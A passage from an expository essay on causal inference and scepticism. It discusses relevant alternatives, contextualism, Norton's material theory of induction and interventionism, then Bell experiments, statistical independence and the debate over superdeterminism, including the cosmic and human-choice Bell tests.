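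**Relevant alternatives.** Fred Dretske rejected the first step in 1970. He argued that a zoo visitor who sees a striped animal in the zebra enclosure can know it is a zebra without checking that it isn't a cleverly painted mule. On his view, to know something we have to rule out only the *relevant* alternatives, such as a horse or an antelope in this case. Scientists work in much this way. The researchers in the hormone trial took precautions against patients guessing what they were taking, but did not try to rule out Descartes' demon.

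It is hard to say which alternatives are relevant without relying on what currently seems sensible. Cheever, for example, thought that vermin weren't worth considering as a cause of typhus. A possibility may deserve attention because there is some evidence for it or because similar things have happened before, but neither is true of a puppeteer. Dretske's view also has the odd consequence that you can know the switch causes the light, see that this implies there is no puppeteer, and still not know that there isn't one.

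**Contextualism** avoids this by letting the standard for "know" vary with the conversation. At home, you can truly say that you know the switch is off, while an electrician about to touch the bare wire can truly say, on the same evidence, "I don't know that it's off." When philosophers discuss demons, the standard rises so high that almost nobody meets it, which is why the sceptic's argument seems strong in a seminar and silly in a workshop. But if contextualism is true, the sceptic is right in the seminar. And because contextualism is a theory about the word "know", it doesn't settle how confident we should be in the switch rather than the puppeteer, since the odds between them are the same in both settings.

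### Is the demon improbable to begin with?

Since the trials can't change those odds, any reason to favour the switch must come from elsewhere. Many philosophers appeal to simplicity. A wire explains why the lamp matches the switch, and the same physics explains toasters and lightning. The puppeteer hypothesis requires a mind with extraordinary powers and a motive for using them on your lamp, and it has to copy all of physics to get the details right, so on this view it should start with a very low probability.

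The argument is attractive, but in *A Material Defense of Inductive Inference* (2014) Norton gives two reasons for caution. One is that nobody has a precise general account of what makes an explanation the best. In 1897 J. J. Thomson concluded that cathode rays were particles because they bend in electric and magnetic fields as charged particles would. In 1927 Davisson and Germer concluded that the rays were waves because they scatter from a nickel crystal as waves would. Norton argues that both inferences were strong because of what physicists already knew about particles and waves, and that general ideas about explanation contributed little. Our preference for the wire may likewise depend mainly on what we know about wires and minds, and we learned all of that in a world that may have a puppeteer.

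The other reason is that a probability with no evidence behind it depends on how we count the possibilities. If we list 999 possible worlds without a puppeteer and one with a puppeteer, and treat them as equally likely, the puppeteer's probability is 0.1 percent, as in the table. But a sceptic can divide the puppeteer's world into a million versions, one for each possible motive. If all the worlds on the new list are equally likely, the probability of a puppeteer is 99.9 percent, although we have learned nothing new. Norton calls the general mistake the "inductive disjunctive fallacy".

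A low starting probability for the puppeteer therefore seems reasonable, but no neutral calculation shows that it is correct. Someone who started with even odds would still have even odds after any number of flips.

### Norton's defence of induction

Norton has his own answer to Hume, which doesn't depend on simplicity. He denies that there are any universal rules of induction to justify. If some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, we can infer that all of them do, but we can't infer that all wax melts at 91°C because some samples do. The two inferences have the same form, but the first is good because samples of a chemical element generally have the same physical properties, while "wax" covers many different mixtures. According to Norton, every good inductive inference depends on a fact like this about its particular subject.

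Those facts need evidence too, and the inferences that support them depend on further facts. Norton replies that every scientific result is supported by other results across the whole of science, sometimes in circles, and that tracing this support never leads to a first principle. He argues that a circle does harm only if it leads to a contradiction or leaves the answer undetermined, and that scientists routinely correct such problems.

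Skeels argues that this doesn't solve Hume's problem, developing an objection by Thomas Kelly. Norton sometimes writes as if the facts justify an inference whether or not anyone knows them. But then a defender of universal rules could say that their rule is justified because nature is in fact uniform, and Hume's problem would be too easy for everyone to solve. At other times Norton writes as if we have to know the facts. But our knowledge is finite, so if each item depends on another, either some of it is unjustified or the justification is circular.

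In the switch example, the relevant fact is that coins have no hidden connection with lamps. If true, it explains why the twenty trials are such good evidence. If there were a puppeteer, it would be false and the inference would be bad, but the inference would look just as good to the person making it. Norton's web of mutual support might not help either. For every finding in physics, there is a matching claim that the puppeteer makes things happen as if that finding were true, and these claims support each other in the same pattern. This seems to be a case in which circular support does leave the answer undetermined, and no experiment could settle it. Norton's theory is more useful against ordinary doubts, because applying it means looking for the particular facts on which an inference depends.

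### Does a method have to answer the sceptic?

Woodward says his theory's main aim is methodological. He accepts that no method can produce causal knowledge from purely non-causal information. Cartwright's slogan for this is "No causes in, no causes out." If this limit applies to every method, it isn't a special weakness of interventionism.

This is a good reply if interventionism is a guide to research. A manual on clinical trials should explain how to conceal the assignments and what to do about patients who drop out. It has no advice on demons because a researcher could do nothing differently. But Baumgartner's complaint remains fair if the theory is also supposed to explain what it *is* for the coin to influence who gets the treatment, and how anyone could know that it does.

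The loss rule from the discussion of paresis gives another reason why researchers can ignore the puppeteer: the less we lose by wrongly treating something as a cause, the less confident we need to be that it is one. With an ordinary confounder, that loss can be large. A woman who takes hormones because of a confounded association pays for the tablets and runs the risks without the protection. But if a puppeteer controls both the switch and the lamp, the light still comes on whenever you flip the switch, as you expected. You lose nothing by relying on the switch, so the level of confidence you need that it is a cause is zero.

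This argument works only if the puppeteer never lets the pattern break. If a demon might stop matching the lamp to the switch next Tuesday, relying on the switch could be harmful. But then the two hypotheses make different predictions, and next Tuesday's trials will be evidence about which is true. The argument also covers only decisions that depend on what will happen. Suppose a switch seems to control an electric fence, and somebody gets hurt when you flip it. If a puppeteer is responsible, the fence would have been live whatever position the switch was in, so you didn't cause the injury. That matters greatly to whether you are to blame, even though you could never observe any difference.

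## Bell experiments: a hidden common cause proposed in physics

A few physicists have seriously proposed that experimenters' choices are correlated in advance with the things they measure, as if a puppeteer controlled both. They want to explain the results of experiments based on a theorem that the physicist John Bell proved in 1964. These experiments use entangled particles, which quantum theory treats as a single system and which give correlated results however far apart they are.

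### Where the limit of 2 comes from

A source sends two entangled photons in opposite directions. Each meets a polariser, a filter that either absorbs the photon or lets it pass, and the experimenters can turn each polariser to 0, 30 or 60 degrees. Andreoletti and Vervoort (2022), in *Superdeterminism*, give the results that quantum theory predicts and experiments confirm:

| Difference between the two angles | Pairs in which one photon passes and the other doesn't |
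|---|---|
| 0° | 0% |
| 30° | 25% |
| 60° | 75% |

The first row suggests an ordinary common cause. Perhaps both photons leave the source with the same instructions, such as "pass at 0 and 30 degrees, but not at 60". That would explain why they always match when the angles are the same, but it can't explain the other rows. If a pair's instructions for 0 and 60 degrees differ, then either those for 0 and 30 differ or those for 30 and 60 do. Each of these happens in 25 percent of pairs, so the instructions for 0 and 60 can differ in at most 50 percent, but in the experiments the results at those angles differ in 75 percent.

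Most experiments test a version of this argument that doesn't need perfect matching. One experimenter, Alice, chooses between two settings on her side, and another, Bob, chooses between two on his. They score a photon that passes as +1 and one that doesn't as −1. Let A₁ and A₂ be the scores that a pair's instructions give for Alice's two settings, and B₁ and B₂ those for Bob's. Then

A₁B₁ + A₁B₂ + A₂B₁ − A₂B₂ = A₁(B₁ + B₂) + A₂(B₁ − B₂)

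If B₁ and B₂ are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is 2 or −2. If they differ, it is the other way round. The total for any pair is therefore 2 or −2, and the average over many pairs must lie between those values. Writing E₁₂ for the average product of the scores when Alice uses her first setting and Bob his second, and so on, we get

S = |E₁₁ + E₁₂ + E₂₁ − E₂₂| ≤ 2

Adding chance events on either side doesn't raise the limit of 2, because we can treat them as further instructions. Quantum theory, however, allows S to reach 2√2, or about 2.83.

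The argument assumes *locality*, which here means that neither person's setting can affect the other's result faster than light. So B₁ is the same whichever setting Alice uses. Experimenters try to ensure this by choosing each setting so late that no light signal could travel from there to the other side before the result is recorded.

### The same assumption as in a clinical trial

Nobody can measure one pair at every combination of settings. Experimenters estimate the four averages from four different batches of pairs, so the limit applies only if the batches are alike, as Tim Palmer's *Bell's Theorem, Non-Computability and Conformal Cyclic Cosmology* (2021) explains. Let λ stand for a pair's instructions and any other hidden properties that determine the results, and let a and b be the two settings. The assumption is then

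P(λ | a, b) = P(λ)

Physicists use *statistical independence* to mean that the settings carry no information about the hidden properties of the pairs. Some call it "free choice", which is misleading because a machine can choose the settings.

A randomised trial relies on the same assumption:

| | Hormone trial | Bell experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers assign | Hormones or placebo | Polariser angles |
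| What they can't see | How prone each woman is to heart disease | Each pair's instructions |
| What they assume | The assignment is independent of how prone she is | The angles are independent of the instructions |

Abellán, Acín and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging local realism with human choices*, describe a Bell test as "a randomized trial". Waegell and McQueen (2025), in *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories*, express the independence assumption in terms of sampling, as the assumption that random selection gives representative samples. An unrepresentative sample misled the magazine *Literary Digest* in 1936, when it polled 2.4 million American voters, most of them wealthy, and predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose. He won by 62 percent to 37. A better sampling method would have corrected that error, but if independence fails in Bell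 experiments, no method of choosing the settings will give representative batches.

**Superdeterminism**, a name that Bell coined, is the view that independence does fail. Andreoletti and Vervoort show how this could produce the results in the first table without any influence between the two sides:

| Angles the experimenters choose | Pairs with one instruction for all three angles | Pairs whose instructions differ at the chosen angles |
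|---|---|---|
| 0° and 30° | 75% | 25% |
| 30° and 60° | 75% | 25% |
| 0° and 60° | 25% | 75% |

Each photon's own instructions determine its result, and every result is correct. But the mixture of photon pairs has to change with the angles the experimenters choose.

### A past cause or a law of nature

Such a correlation could come from a common past cause, an earlier event that influences both the angles Alice and Bob choose and the instructions the photons carry. This would violate condition M3 on interventions, as the puppeteer does, though the event needn't have a purpose.

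The other possibility is that the laws of nature rule out certain combinations of settings and hidden properties, without any earlier event causing this. In *Rethinking Superdeterminism*, Hossenfelder and Palmer (2019) compare this to the Pauli exclusion principle, under which two electrons can't be in the same state. Nobody looks for a past event to explain that restriction. A constraint like this would instead violate M4, the condition that covers correlations without a causal explanation.

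The Nobel-winning physicist Gerard 't Hooft has proposed that the universe is a *cellular automaton*, a grid that changes in discrete steps according to a fixed rule. As Hossenfelder and Palmer describe it, the universe is always in one definite state. Quantum theory also describes superpositions, such as a photon being in a combination of "passed" and "absorbed", but 't Hooft doesn't count the ones we never observe as real states. Experiments must end in definite results, and because the rule links earlier states to later ones, this restricts what the earlier states could have been. These restrictions correlate the settings with the particles. If we imagine Alice choosing a different angle, we must also imagine a different past, and we can't assume that the photons would have been the same. The theory predicts little because it still lacks a rule for selecting the universe's initial state.

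Hossenfelder and Palmer favour the second possibility. In Palmer's *invariant set theory*, the only physically possible states are those on a certain fractal, a shape with gaps at every scale. Suppose Alice and Bob measure a pair at one combination of settings. The state in which Bob had measured the same pair at his other setting falls in a gap, so it could not have occurred. *Supermeasured* (Hance, Hossenfelder and Palmer, 2022) derives this from a rule that certain quantities in the theory must be rational numbers. If an angle is a rational fraction of a full turn, its cosine is irrational except in a few special cases, so a state that obeys the rule usually stops obeying it when only one setting changes.

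Hossenfelder (2020), in *Superdeterminism*, also describes a version in which a particle's behaviour depends on the detector settings at the time of measurement. The experimenters can then choose any settings, and the correlation needn't exist when the particles leave the source. In an exchange with her beneath his 2022 blog post *On tardigrades, superdeterminism, and the struggle for sanity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that if Bob's results can depend on Alice's setting, the theory has the non-locality it was supposed to avoid. Hossenfelder's answer is that the setting appears in the law and nothing travels between the detectors. That doesn't seem to explain what makes Bob's particle follow a setting chosen far away.

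She also rejects interventionism as a guide to such questions, because "agents" and "interventions" are large-scale notions that don't belong in fundamental physics. This is only partly fair, since Pearl and Woodward define interventions without agents. Invariant set theory poses a harder problem for them. We would normally find the effect of Alice's setting by changing it while leaving the pair's hidden properties alone, but the theory rules out that combination. Woodward accepts physically impossible interventions if a theory predicts what would follow from them, but invariant set theory gives no result for this one.

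### Letting quasars and people choose

Between 2015 and 2017, groups in Delft, Vienna and Munich and at NIST, the US standards institute, ran Bell experiments that ensured locality and detected enough particles to rule out a biased sample. *Analysis of assumptions in BIG Bell Test experiments* (2019) lists how probable their data would be if the limit of 2 held. The probability was 4 percent for Delft, about 1 in 10 million for NIST, and far smaller for Munich and Vienna. The groups used physical devices to choose the settings, so a cause acting just before each measurement could still have influenced both the devices and the particles.

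Other physicists have tried to push any such cause further into the past. A pilot experiment, published in 2017, used light from stars in the Milky Way to choose the settings, so a common cause would have had to act at least about 600 years earlier. Rauch, Handsteiner and colleagues (2018), in *Cosmic Bell Test using Random Measurement Settings from High-Redshift Quasars*, pushed it much further back by using light from quasars, extremely bright galactic centres visible across most of the universe. On 11 January 2018, two large telescopes on the Canary Island of La Palma each collected light from a different quasar, one for each side of the experiment. The colour of each arriving photon, redder or bluer, determined the angle of the polariser on that side.

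| | First pair of quasars | Second pair of quasars |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the light that set Alice's angle | 7.78 billion years | 3.22 billion years |
| Age of the light that set Bob's angle | 12.21 billion years | 12.21 billion years |
| Length of the run | 17 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Measured S | 2.65 | 2.63 |
| Standard deviations above the limit | 9.3 | 7.1 |

A common cause of the first result would have had to act at least 7.78 billion years ago, before the earth existed. Rauch and colleagues calculate that their experiment excludes 96 percent of the region of space and time from which a cause could have reached it, while the pilot excluded about a hundred-thousandth of one percent. They assume that nothing selectively altered the colour of the light on its way, and that the photons they detected were typical.

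Abellán and colleagues let people choose the settings instead, as Bell had once suggested. On 30 November 2016, participants around the world played an online game in which they typed zeros and ones as unpredictably as they could. About 100,000 people took part over the whole project and made 97,347,490 choices, which went to 13 experiments in 12 laboratories on five continents. The results strongly contradicted the limit. The players' choices weren't very random, since they typed 0 about 52 percent of the time and switched digits too often. But a pattern in the choices doesn't by itself undermine the results, as long as the choices are independent of the particles' hidden properties.

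Human choices are too slow for a strict test of locality. Light could cross the earth's diameter in 43 milliseconds, so a signal carrying the choice could reach the other detector before the measurement. Abellán and colleagues still held that, if human choices are free, their experiment ruled out hidden influences on the settings. Hossenfelder and Palmer reply that "one cannot prove freedom of choice by assuming freedom of choice".

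They are right about the logic. If everything in the universe has common causes in the Big Bang, so do quasars and people, and the quasar experiment only shows that a common cause must be very old. If the correlation comes from a law rather than a past event, using older light doesn't make that explanation less likely. As with the coin tosses and the puppeteer, a value of 2.65 is just as probable under a superdeterministic theory built to match quantum theory as under quantum theory itself. But the experiments do make a past common cause much harder to believe in, because a cause that reached Alice's photons and a quasar's light by separate routes would have had to match them to within microseconds after billions of years.

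### The tobacco objection

Abner Shimony, Michael Horne and John Clauser objected in 1976 that one can always suppose something in the past controlled an experimenter's random choices. They wrote that scientists who take this possibility seriously have "abandoned in advance the whole enterprise of discovering the laws of nature" by experiment.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin applies the objection to tobacco. He imagines a lobbyist who first claims, like Fisher, that a common cause makes people both smoke and get cancer. Researchers then toss coins to choose which mice to expose to smoke, and those mice get cancer. The lobbyist replies that the coin tosses somehow picked the mice that were going to get cancer anyway.

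If 10 of 20 mice were going to get cancer anyway, a random division into two equal groups would have only a 1 in 184,756 chance of putting all 10 in the smoke group. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for such a result, but the calculation gives no evidence against a rigged assignment like the puppeteer's.

Aaronson illustrates the point with a demon that tampers with the random numbers in a clinical trial. He asks why, if the universe allows such correlations in Bell experiments, they appear only where quantum theory already predicts S above 2, and never as telepathy or a ruined drug trial. Augustin Baas and Baptiste Le Bihan add that claiming a general failure of independence would undermine itself, because the evidence for any physical theory comes from experiments that assume independence.

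### Could the failure be limited to quantum systems?

Hossenfelder replies that scientists assume independence in trials with mice because the assumption helps to explain a great deal of data. The lobbyist's story would fit any result, so it explains nothing. She adds that other typically quantum effects disappear in large objects, so we should expect this one to do the same.

This is a good reason to keep trusting medical trials. It may not answer Aaronson, though, because a Bell experiment isn't purely microscopic. The photons are tiny, but the correlation has to include whatever determines the settings, such as telescopes, quasars or 100,000 people with phones. Waegell and McQueen point out that researchers could use the same coin tosses to assign patients in a drug trial and to set the polarisers in a Bell experiment. A limited form of superdeterminism would require the tosses to give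 representative groups of patients but unrepresentative batches of photons. They consider this logically consistent but say that its defenders need to explain the difference. Eddy Chen's *Bell's Theorem, Quantum Probabilities, and Superdeterminism* (2020) likewise notes that the batches must differ whatever randomising method the experimenters use.

Andreoletti and Vervoort suggest that everything was connected at the Big Bang, but that the connections between ordinary things are now too weak to measure. In their own example, however, the connection between the pairs' instructions and the experimenters' choice of angles is strong. The share of pairs with different instructions at 0 and 60 degrees is 75 percent when the experimenters choose those angles, but would be at most 25 percent in either of the other batches. Other models need much less dependence, but still enough to raise S from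 2 to about 2.83.

### Is it really a conspiracy?

Many critics say that superdeterminism requires a conspiracy. Andreoletti and Vervoort trace this complaint to an odd counterfactual: "If Alice and Bob had chosen other angles, the source would have sent a different mixture of photons." They compare it with a puzzle about time travel. A time traveller who tries to kill his younger self must fail, perhaps by slipping on a banana skin. We should expect some accident *given that the attempt fails*, even though it sounds absurd that every such attempt would meet with one. Similarly, given that nature is local and that quantum theory's predictions hold, we should expect a different mixture of photons if the angles had been different.

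That conditional is true, but the tobacco lobbyist can use one just like it. If smoke is harmless and only the mice exposed to it got cancer, the coin must have picked out the susceptible mice. Each conditional supports its conclusion only if we accept its assumptions. Andreoletti and Vervoort have a better reason to accept theirs, since locality fits well with relativity, while nothing in biology suggests that smoke is harmless.

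Hance and colleagues argue that independence can fail in Bell's formula without any conspiracy. The probabilities in the formula combine how the hidden properties are distributed over the possible states with how much weight the laws give to each region of those states. If the laws give no weight to some combinations of properties and settings, the formula for independence fails even when the distribution is uniform.

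Suppose λ is a number between 0 and 1, and we randomly divide a huge list of such numbers among the four combinations of settings. No number appears under two combinations, but the four resulting lists look statistically alike. The theory's laws can then weight the possible results within each list to match quantum theory. Hance and colleagues say that such a theory is no more finely tuned than quantum theory, because it uses the same information.

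They also show that one can always move a correlation from the distribution into the space of possible states without changing any observable probability. This seems to weaken their reply to the tobacco objection, because the lobbyist could say that "healthy mouse in the smoke group" isn't a possible state, and no experiment would count against this. The physicists could distinguish their position from the lobbyist's with a simple law that determines which states are possible and also predicts something new. Invariant set theory has a candidate for such a law, but Hance and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't yet describe how states change over time.

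Waegell and McQueen aren't satisfied either. They call a theory conspiratorial if it implies that experimenters' evidence systematically misleads them about what they could have measured. By that definition, a lawlike constraint is as conspiratorial as a past cause. They also argue that in Palmer's 2024 version of invariant set theory, the experimenters' free choices help determine the hidden state everywhere at once, which in their view makes the theory non-local and no longer superdeterministic.

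### Correlations that have to cancel

Christopher Wood and Robert Spekkens argued in a 2015 paper that causal explanations of Bell experiments need finely tuned parameters. In a common-cause explanation, a hidden factor influences both Alice's angle and Bob's result, so the angle and the result should normally be correlated. But in experiments, Bob's photon passes half the time whatever angle Alice chooses.

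Suppose Bob's polariser is at 60 degrees and Alice's is at 0. The instructions for those two angles differ in 75 percent of the pairs. Bob's photon must pass in half of these pairs and be blocked in the other half. If the split were 60 to 40, and the other 25 percent of pairs were evenly divided, his photon would pass 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 57.5 percent of the time. If it still passed half the time when Alice chose 30 degrees, Bob could work out her choice from his results, and she could send him messages faster than light. The hidden factor's influences must cancel exactly to prevent this, as the pill's two effects on thrombosis did in Hesslow's example, so such models violate faithfulness.

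The same problem affects explanations in which Alice's setting influences Bob's result faster than light, since that influence also can't change how often his photon passes. So Wood and Spekkens's argument isn't a reason to prefer those explanations to superdeterminism. It may instead suggest that ordinary causal models don't suit entangled particles.

Hossenfelder objects that we can call a parameter finely tuned only if we know how likely its other values were. A pen balanced on its tip is suspicious because we know from experience how easily pens fall over, but we have no experience of universes with other laws. The objection is reasonable, and a law that treated "pass" and "absorb" symmetrically would produce the even split without coincidence. But superdeterminists would then need to supply that law. Hossenfelder agrees that whether a theory is finely tuned depends on its details, and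 says that only toy models exist so far.

### Recent assessments and possible tests

Kitajima (2025), in *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science*, compares superdeterminism with the view that independence holds and one of Bell's other assumptions fails. He judges both by Henk de Regt's, Thomas Kuhn's and Imre Lakatos's accounts of what makes a scientific theory good, and finds that superdeterminism currently does worse on all three. Waegell and McQueen, who also use Lakatos's account, call superdeterminism "pre-scientific" because it has not produced confirmed new predictions and it is too early to say that it never will.

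Philosophers and physicists also disagree about which theories count as superdeterministic. Waegell (2026), in *On measurement, superdeterminism, free will, and contextuality*, applies the term to any theory that systematically violates independence, and sets a standard a theory must meet before we can conclude that it isn't superdeterministic. *The burden of Fundamentality* (2026) uses Pearl-style causal models to argue that violating independence isn't enough to make a theory superdeterministic. One reason is *retrocausality*, the idea that Alice's measurement affects the photons earlier, when they leave the source. On Woodward's definition, the photons' hidden properties would then be an effect of her setting, not a confounder, and her choice could still be a proper intervention.

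Hossenfelder and Palmer accept that more Bell experiments won't settle the matter. They suggest repeatedly measuring very small, cold systems in quick succession, with as little change in the detector as possible. If hidden properties determine the results, nearly identical starting conditions should give similar results, whereas quantum theory predicts no such pattern. Aaronson replies that physicists have already looked many times for departures from quantum theory's probabilities and found none, and that no number of further failures to find them would rule out superdeterminism. 't Hooft makes a different prediction, that quantum computers will never outperform classical computers of similar size that could operate at the smallest physical scale. Aaronson doesn't see why this follows from superdeterminism, since the same hidden correlations could presumably also produce the results of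 a working quantum computer.
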